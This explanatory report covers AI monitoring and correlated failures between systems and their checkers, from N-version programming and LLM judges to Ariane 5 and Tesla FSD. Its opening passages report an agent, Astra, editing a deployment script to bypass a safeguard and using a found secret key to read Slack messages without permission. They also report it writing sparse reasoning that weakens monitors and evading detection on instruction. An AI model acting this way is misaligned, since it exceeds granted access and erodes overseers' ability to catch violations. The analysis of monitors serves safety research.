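Whether an agent has exceeded its permissions can depend heavily on how a request is interpreted. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, so Astra changed the deployment script to permit an exception. The user had asked for the deployment but had not clearly given permission to alter the safeguard. In another case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret key and used it to read Slack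 messages, although the conversation did not show permission to do so.

The monitor in this simulation judged behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before and between actions. Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, so part of the drop in flagged violations could come from violations the monitor missed. Other tests, including some that checked actions directly, also found fewer violations by Astra, so missed violations are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

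### Reading the model's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can reveal things that its actions don't. An agent that fails a safety test on purpose may act just like one that lacks the ability to pass, but its reasoning may show the difference. OpenAI compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. It scored each monitor on how many cases of a given behaviour it caught and how many other cases it correctly cleared. Monitors that could read the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs.

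Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that read everything also generally scored lower. The main cause was that Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer. In a test on health questions, however, even long reasoning justified an answer as if it had been reached independently, when a patient's opinion had influenced it.

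Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. But part of the improvement, which OpenAI does not count as a gain in honesty, came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less well.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges this decline and calls for ways of checking models beyond reading their reasoning. It adds that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it overstepped less often than Sol in the company's tests. That argument relies on the model's good behaviour while one of the main tools for checking that behaviour has become less informative. OpenAI is investigating other signals, including the model's internal activations, which a monitor could read even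 when the model writes nothing.

In the released product, the monitor reads Astra's reasoning, actions and conversation, and can pause or end a session when it detects a potentially serious violation. It covers most uses in which Astra can operate tools, but for some requests it can't link separate steps into one sequence or stop the agent automatically. It also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first. OpenAI warns that it may miss violations or step in after harm has occurred. If the agent deleted a database with no backup, for example, an alarm a few seconds later wouldn't restore the data.

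## How much protection does a monitor add if it fails on the same cases?

A monitor protects people only from the failures it catches. The rate of undetected failures is

P(undetected failure) = P(system fails) × P(monitor misses | system fails),

where the bar means "given that". If a network mislabels 1% of images and its monitor misses 10% of those errors, 0.1% of all images end in an undetected error. The formula always holds, but the second factor has to be the miss rate on this system's own failures in actual use. Engineers often have a different number, such as the miss rate on staged failures or on another model's mistakes. That number can be far too low, because a monitor that does well on other cases may still be weak exactly where the system is weak.

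### From two error rates to a joint failure rate

Suppose the monitor is a second network that answers the same yes-or-no question and raises an alarm when the two answers differ. An error then goes undetected only if both networks are wrong. Over all inputs, let the system be wrong with probability a and the monitor with probability b. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability ab. The covariance of the two errors is the amount by which the true joint probability exceeds ab, and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Rearranging gives

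P(both wrong) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

With a = 1% and b = 10%, the square root is about 0.030. A correlation of 0.2 therefore adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that both fail, raising it from the 0.1% expected under independence to about 0.7%.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the system's errors missed | Errors among answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10% | 0.11% |
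| 0.05 | 0.25% | 25% | 0.28% |
| 0.1 | 0.40% | 40% | 0.44% |
| 0.2 | 0.70% | 70% | 0.77% |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | over 99% | 1.09% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the monitor misses about 70% of the system's failures, although its own error rate is still 10%. That correlation is high for these error rates. The maximum is about 0.30, because the two networks can't both be wrong more often than the system alone is. In the last row, the answers that pass the monitor are slightly worse than the system's unmonitored answers, because the monitor catches almost no errors and its false alarms remove correct answers.

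The monitor flags 10.8% of answers if the errors are independent and 9.6% if the correlation is 0.2, so an engineer who only counted the alarms might think the monitor had improved.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If each system misses a fault with probability p, the probability that both miss it rises linearly with the correlation between their misses, from p² at zero correlation to p at full correlation, where the auditor adds no protection.

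### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Two components can fail together even if separate teams built them and they share no code. Suppose 1% of a car's camera images show fog. In fog, the system is wrong 80% of the time and the monitor 85%. In clear weather, the rates are 0.2% and 9.2%. Within each kind of weather, the two sets of errors are independent. Overall, the system is wrong on 1% of images, the monitor on 10%, and both on 0.7%. These rates match the example with a correlation of 0.2, and here the correlation comes entirely from the fog.

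Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. They considered programs that separate teams write to the same requirements. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. Later researchers call this function the difficulty of the input. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arrive in use, the chance that both fail is

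E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard, so assuming independence usually makes a pair of programs look safer than it is. This holds even if the teams worked in isolation. When the input is known, learning that one program failed doesn't change the probability that the other will. But when we know only that the first program failed, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second program is more likely than usual to fail too.

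*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs in use. If two such programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. If one program served as a check on the other, it would miss 64% of the other's failures.

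Eckhardt and Lee point out that even very reliable programs may not fail independently, because independence depends on how much the probability of failure varies from input to input. If programs almost never fail but do so on the same few inputs, a second program adds little protection.

They also studied majority votes among several programs. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they assumed a plausible distribution in which a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence.

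Majority voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of possible programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails 65% of the time, and a vote among nine fails 73% of the time.

### Different methods can do better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team draws from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

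E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose a car detects pedestrians with an ordinary camera and uses a thermal camera as the monitor, with half the driving at night and half on hot days. The ordinary camera's network is wrong 1.8% of the time at night and 0.2% by day. The thermal monitor is wrong 2% of the time at night but 18% on hot days, when the road can be as warm as a person. Their average error rates are again 1% and 10%, but they are both wrong at the same time only 0.036% of the time. The monitor therefore misses 3.6% of the system's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were independent and 70% in the fog example.

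*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes negative covariance as unlikely in practice, but treats Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case even when the covariance is positive. Mixing two methods never leads to more joint failures than the average of pairing each method with itself. Engineers therefore have a good reason to build a monitor differently from the system. To calculate how much they will gain, they would need both difficulty functions, and estimating one for a new system would mean building many versions of it.

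### Shared parts and the beta factor

Some joint failures have a more direct cause, such as a dead sensor that both components rely on. Reliability engineers often describe these with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that make both fail at once, and the rest are independent.

Let γ be the probability of a common cause and q the probability that a component fails when there is none. Each component then fails with probability p = γ + (1 − γ)q, and β is γ/p. The chance that k components all fail is

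γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

If p is 1% and β is 10%, then γ is 0.1%. Adding a second component cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.108%. A third cuts it to just above 0.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 0.1%.

For a monitor, β is also the lowest possible miss rate. If 90% of a system's failures come from causes it shares with its monitor, the monitor can catch at most 10% of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a β of 90% for an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it audits. They also assume that an internal audit team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. Under these assumptions, a conventional audit reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could have seen. Neither the 90% nor the 60% was measured. Safety engineers usually estimate β with a checklist of what the components have in common, which also relies partly on judgement.

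The model treats components with no shared parts as independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this is too optimistic, since some inputs are hard for every component. Removing shared parts eliminates one source of joint failure, but components can still fail together in conditions such as fog.

Two checks can also fail together because they share something other than hardware. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. A Python program and a set of database queries calculated each published number separately, and the software could finish only if the results matched. The two methods agreed on all seven numbers, but three were wrong. The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit. Both methods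 gave 932, but a later check of the objects' histories gave 220.

Both methods had imported the same list of status codes and treated any code missing from it as "still in orbit". When one catalogue ended a spacecraft's record at its docking and the other recorded its later landing, the software counted a contradiction. The two calculations used different tools but relied on the same mistaken assumption, so their errors on this point were perfectly correlated.

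Rovai then asked three Claude models to write a second check of the faulty number. In 72 of 75 trials, the new program again returned 932, even though some prompts asked for an independent method or forbade reusing the existing code. When the prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs still repeated the error. The experiment covers only one task and one family of models, so it doesn't establish a general error rate. But it shows that a model asked for an independent check may still repeat the original error.

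### Why more monitors stop helping

Engineers who distrust one monitor may average the suspicion scores of several. If each of n scores has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding monitors shrinks the second part towards zero but doesn't change the first, ρσ². Using n monitors gives the same variance as using n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and that number never exceeds 1/ρ.

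| Monitors used | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |

If monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of any number of them is no more accurate than averaging the scores of two independent monitors. Each score can be treated as the right score plus an error shared by all the monitors and an individual error. Averaging cancels the individual errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared error, which is the same in every score. If fog lowers every monitor's suspicion score by 0.3, it lowers the average by 0.3 too. Running the same language model 20 times to judge one answer also leaves the error that the runs share.

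In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar floor for large groups of AI agents built on one model. Adding monitors does not remove this floor, so they recommend limiting dependence on any single model beforehand. Their paper is preliminary and uses illustrative numbers, but the floor follows from the same arithmetic.

### A checker simple enough to be perfect

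Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way around part of this problem in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of errors. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might have been able to claim it had no design faults.

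Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". It is perfect if it will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system A fails when the reactor needs shutting down, and p_B the chance that the simple system B is not perfect. They then make a very pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so the chance of a joint failure is at most

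p_A × p_B.

Multiplying is valid here, although it would be wrong for two ordinary failure rates. A's failure suggests that the situation is hard, which makes an ordinary backup more likely to fail too. But whether B contains a fault doesn't change from one situation to the next, so a hard situation doesn't make a fault in B more likely.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails during testing because its engineers misunderstood the requirements, the engineers who built B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both. With a one-in-1,000 chance that A fails, a one-in-100 chance that B is imperfect and a C of one in 100,000, the bound is

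0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002.

Common causes account for half of this. If engineers reduced the first two probabilities to one in 10,000 each, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of the common causes. Guidance for British nuclear power stations recommends against claiming a common-cause probability below one in 100,000.

Engineers can also state how confident they are in each number. If they are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the product bound is below one in 100 million, because the chance that at least one of the two claims is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, or 15%.

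For a monitor that watches a system in continuous operation, the bound becomes the rate of failures from shared mechanisms, plus the rate of the system's other failures multiplied by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If a controller breaks a safety rule once in 10,000 hours and its monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is one undetected violation in 10 million hours. But if both use a sensor that gives false readings once in a million hours, the shared term is ten times as large as the product, and further work on the monitor's code would then barely lower the bound.

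The argument works only if the checker is simple enough for engineers to examine completely, preferably with a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider a chance of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for such a checker, but they admit that nobody has experience in estimating it. A neural network with millions of parameters will certainly be wrong on some inputs, so the argument supports rule-based checkers, such as those in Simplex, much more than learned ones. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later studied the less demanding claim that a checker is "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

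A monitor also has to test the right thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and took it as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the connection, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to regain control. Proving that the monitor met its requirements would not have prevented this, because it did meet them.

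Other parts of the machine can also undo the separation between a monitor and the system it checks. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the aircraft rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both pump computers had failed, possibly to avoid false alarms. The same wrong assumption about what counts as a healthy computer had therefore disabled both the pumps and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

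### How many failures it takes to measure a miss rate

When a monitor is too complex to prove perfect, engineers have to measure its miss rate on real failures. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the monitor catches all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. The table assumes that the monitor misses nothing in the test and that the system fails once per 1,000 tasks.

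| To show a miss rate below | Failures needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |

If the monitor misses one failure, showing that it misses at most 1% of failures takes about 470 failures instead of 300. A better system also takes longer to test because it fails less often.

Someone also has to find the failures, including those that raised no alarm. Checking 300,000 tasks at ten seconds each takes about 830 hours, and many tasks take far longer to check. Engineers can collect failures faster by staging them, such as by adding artificial fog to images, but the miss rate on staged failures may differ from the rate on real ones.

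The failures must be independent as well. Three hundred failures from ten foggy drives may be much weaker evidence than 300 from separate drives. If the monitor catches either every failure in a drive or none of them, there are only ten independent cases, and the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 1% to 26%.

Littlewood and colleagues made the same calculation for whole systems. To be 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need to see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For a limit of once in 10,000 demands, they need 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for Sizewell's primary protection system, so testing on this scale is feasible for some machines.

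Any change to the software can invalidate earlier test results. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a repaired program as new and counting only the tests since the repair, because a repair can introduce new faults. Changing the system that a monitor checks can also invalidate the monitor's results, because the new version may fail on different cases. A company that updates its language model every two months would have to collect its 300 failures within each two-month period.

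## How often do systems and their checkers fail together?

In theory, errors shared by a system and its monitor can make the monitor almost useless, but only experiments can show how common such errors are. Software is well suited to these experiments because many people or AI models can write the same program. Researchers can then run every version on the same inputs and treat each one as a possible checker for the others.

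### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming means running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. In the 1980s, calculations of its benefit usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. The Airbus A310 already used the idea in its slat and flap controls, which ran two different programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long.

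Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then simulated years of use by running all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs and comparing their answers with those of a reference program.

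The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The results also show how well one program would have worked as a monitor for another. For a randomly chosen pair, both programs failed on about 13 inputs in a million, roughly 36 times as many as expected if programs failed independently. Since the average program failed on about 700 inputs, a second program would have caught about 98% of the failures. Some pairs were much worse, such as one Virginia program that failed on 71 inputs and two California programs that each failed on the same 71. Either California program would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures,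 unless their wrong answers differed.

Many of the shared failures came from mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the cosine barely changes near zero. The cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians are 0.9999995 and 0.9999980, which a program that compares only a limited number of digits may treat as equal. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers handled only one of the two cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, so they blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding.

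### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped introduce N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programs were small, that the students had not followed a disciplined development process and that the testing was inadequate. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams had written a program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. They concluded that good practice could prevent most shared errors.

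Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count because different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, as happened in their own experiment. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for this. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs that used a development method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed it, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The NASA evidence is the strongest part of the reply because it addresses the complaint about method with data.

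Some of the criticism still limits what the experiment can show. The programs averaged 554 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures on this problem were not independent and that reliability calculations should not assume they are. They did not claim that voting was useless, and in their data a vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. In the NASA study, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 30.

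Better testing might not remove the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. This may be because the people who write the tests overlook the same cases as the programmers.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers used the original specification and 69 combinations of five agent products, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs.

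This time 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the ten found in 1986, but it does not mean that AI programmers are more independent than students, because the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 15 fail. Among the 21 programs that ever failed, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

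Most of these failures had the same cause. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this error would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in programs from several agents and in all three languages.

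Ron and colleagues then used the recorded results to simulate a vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they call strong evidence that the technique is useful. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting helped much less against the shared circle error, because two programs that had it outvoted a third that was right. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, but the other groups failed on an average of 416 inputs.

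A broader study found a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, then used the test results to simulate votes among the programs. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a vote among five did so 91% of the time. That gain was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed. When the researchers read the faulty code, they found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

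### Language models that are wrong together

When a language model checks another model's answer, it may accept the mistakes it would have made itself. Researchers studying this need to separate shared mistakes from agreement that comes from both models being good. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

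Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity score that corrects for agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, the score is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two models agree on 91% of the questions and would agree on 82% by chance, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Independent errors give a score of 0. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

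The researchers then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

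The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the weaker model higher. Judges also favored models from other companies if their answers were similar, so choosing a judge from another company does not reliably remove the bias.

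Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured agreement on mistakes more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time.

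Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models had different architectures and came from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. Two good models can give the same correct answer to a question and both be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors as it improves. The models in both studies are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the trend may have changed since.

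Undetected errors can become less common even as a system and its checker make more similar errors. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions and its checker misses 30% of those errors, 6% of all answers are undetected errors. If a newer model is wrong on 5% of questions and its checker misses 60% of those errors, the figure falls to 3%. The newer system is safer, but its checker adds less protection, and users can learn less about how often the system is wrong from how often the two disagree.

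### When agreement hides the dangerous cases

Many systems call a person only when two components disagree. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured what this approach misses in a system that sorts network traffic alerts into four severity levels. One component, a random forest, takes a vote among 500 decision trees. The other, a nearest-neighbour classifier, uses the labels of the five most similar cases in the training data. The methods are very different, but both components learn from the same data and use the same 30 measurements.

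On 82,332 test records, which mixed real normal traffic with simulated attacks, the random forest was wrong 19.3% of the time and the other component 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When the random forest was wrong, the other component was also wrong about 69% of the time.

The most dangerous error is to rate an alert as less severe than it is. When the components disagreed, the system used the more severe rating, which removed 92.8% of these errors in those cases. Of the 1,793 that remained across all cases, 1,625 (90.6%) occurred when the components agreed. That share is so high partly because the rule had already removed most of the errors that occurred when they disagreed. Working backwards, about 41% of these errors would have occurred under agreement without the rule. That is still a serious weakness for a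 system that asks for help only when its components disagree.

McDonnell and colleagues added a check for alerts that both components rated as normal but with probabilities spread across several levels. The check sent 6.8% of all records to an analyst and reduced dangerous errors from 2.18% to 1.70% of records, assuming the analyst was always right.

They also enlarged the random forest. Its accuracy rose by about half a percentage point, but the components disagreed on fewer records (13.8% instead of 15.3%), and dangerous errors before the analyst check rose from 1.83% to 2.18%, so the whole system became slightly less safe. This is not strong evidence of a general rule, because the effect is small and the researchers changed the number of input measurements at the same time. The four measures they tracked changed in the same directions on a second dataset of real hospital records, though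 by even less.

### A backup with the same software

Two components with the same software can fail together with near certainty, because any input that makes one fail will also make the other fail. The standard example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, which the inquiry board described in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket had two units with identical hardware and software for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one backup.

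About 37 seconds after the engine start sequence began, the software tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in a 16-bit format, which holds values only up to 32,767. The number was too large, and the backup shut down. The active unit failed for the same reason 72 milliseconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

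The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the number small, and the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The designers had added the backup to protect against random hardware faults, and it would probably have worked well for those, but it offered no protection against a design error that both units contained.

Components can also share a much smaller piece of software, such as the list of status codes behind the satellite-catalogue project's wrong count of 932. The project had another check, which tested the data against a set of formal rules and found 3,564 problems. That total exactly matched the sum of six of the published counts, but this didn't confirm them. The rules selected the same items as the counts, so the totals would have matched however wrong the counts were.

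Rovai first corrected the count to 261 by reading the catalogue's definitions of the codes. That figure was also wrong, because the corrected software treated every exploded or collided object as destroyed. Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, two satellites that collided in 2009, are still listed in orbit as later phases of the same objects. Three automatic checks added after the first error did not detect the second. One tested whether every status code had a category, but not whether the category was correct, so it missed two codes that were in the wrong one. Rovai reached the final count of 220 from a file of the objects' later histories, which the original software had not read.

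### What reduces joint failures?

The studies above tested several ways to make failures less alike. The next table compares the effects. The measures differ between rows, so only the direction and rough size of each change can be compared.

| Change | Measure | Before | After | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different programming language | Pairs of faulty programs that failed on exactly the same inputs | 63% | 55% | AI-written programs, random simulated inputs |
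| Different coding agent | Same measure | 65% | 55% | AI-written programs, random simulated inputs |
| Several models instead of one | Share of the ideal gain from voting | Under 30% | 43–44% across all groups | Votes simulated from test results |
| Different learning method, network alerts | Correlation of errors | 0.61 | 0.52 | Partly simulated data |
| Different learning method, hospital readmissions | Correlation of errors | 0.28 | 0.70 | Real patient records |

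Changing the programming language made little difference, as one would expect if the error is in the geometry. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, the choice of models mattered much more than the language or the wording of the prompt. Using several models helps, but the voting groups still lost more than half of the benefit they would have had if their programs failed independently. A single good program can sometimes do better than a varied group. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any of the million inputs.

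Switching to a different method can reduce dangerous errors or increase them. In the last two rows of the table, McDonnell and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine, which separates categories by drawing boundaries between them. On network alerts, this reduced dangerous errors by 0.64 percentage points, although the system's overall accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On hospital readmissions, the support vector machine made many of the same mistakes as the random forest, and dangerous errors rose by 3.1 percentage points. Engineers could not have predicted these results from the names of the methods, so they have to measure the effect on their own data.

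Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that fixed analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence between an AI programmer and its checker for the kinds of fault they cover. A tool that tests whether a program reads beyond the end of a list applies the same rule whoever wrote the code, and it has not learned from the same examples as the programmer. Ghanem does not measure this independence, but the argument agrees with the case for simple checkers in the previous section.

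AI reviewers that rely on the same evidence can fail together, even if they use different models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers five AI reviewers deciding whether to approve a risky change to a computer system, such as deleting a copy of a database. Three approvals are enough. If three reviewers read the same out-of-date status report, that one fault can produce all three approvals. Adding reviewers does not help if three approvals are still enough, because the same three can still approve the change. If the reviewers instead use separate sources, such as network traffic, signals from the running services and the database's own log, one faulty source can no longer mislead them all.

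He and Yu support this with proofs and simulations, not with records from working systems. They note that separate sources do not protect against a fault in a model that all the reviewers share. The satellite catalogue gives some practical support, since a new source of information exposed an error that further checks of the old data had missed. The equivalent for physical machines is a separate sensor, but none of these experiments measured how much a second sensor reduces joint failures.

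Engineers can test any remedy with a ratio that Ghanem proposes, which is the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. If a code reviewer misses 40% of the flaws that an AI programmer introduces but only 10% of similar flaws that someone else planted, the ratio is 4. A ratio near 1 suggests that the system and checker fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means that the checker is especially good at catching this system's mistakes. The planted flaws must be about as hard to find as the real ones, or the ratio will reflect the difference in difficulty.

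## What do accidents and recalls of automated vehicles show?

Researchers chose or staged most of the failures in the experiments described so far. Accident investigations and recall reports cover unplanned failures of vehicles in ordinary use, and they sometimes show whether any part of the vehicle produced a sign of trouble beforehand. A monitor that gave no sign needs a different repair from one whose warning came too late or did not change what the vehicle did.

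### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls the car's speed while a human driver watches the road, so it is a Level 2 system. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also added a monitor, the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

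The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary of the first stage of the investigation, counts nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA does not separate the crashes with a late alert from those with none, so it isn't clear how often the monitor detected a problem at all.

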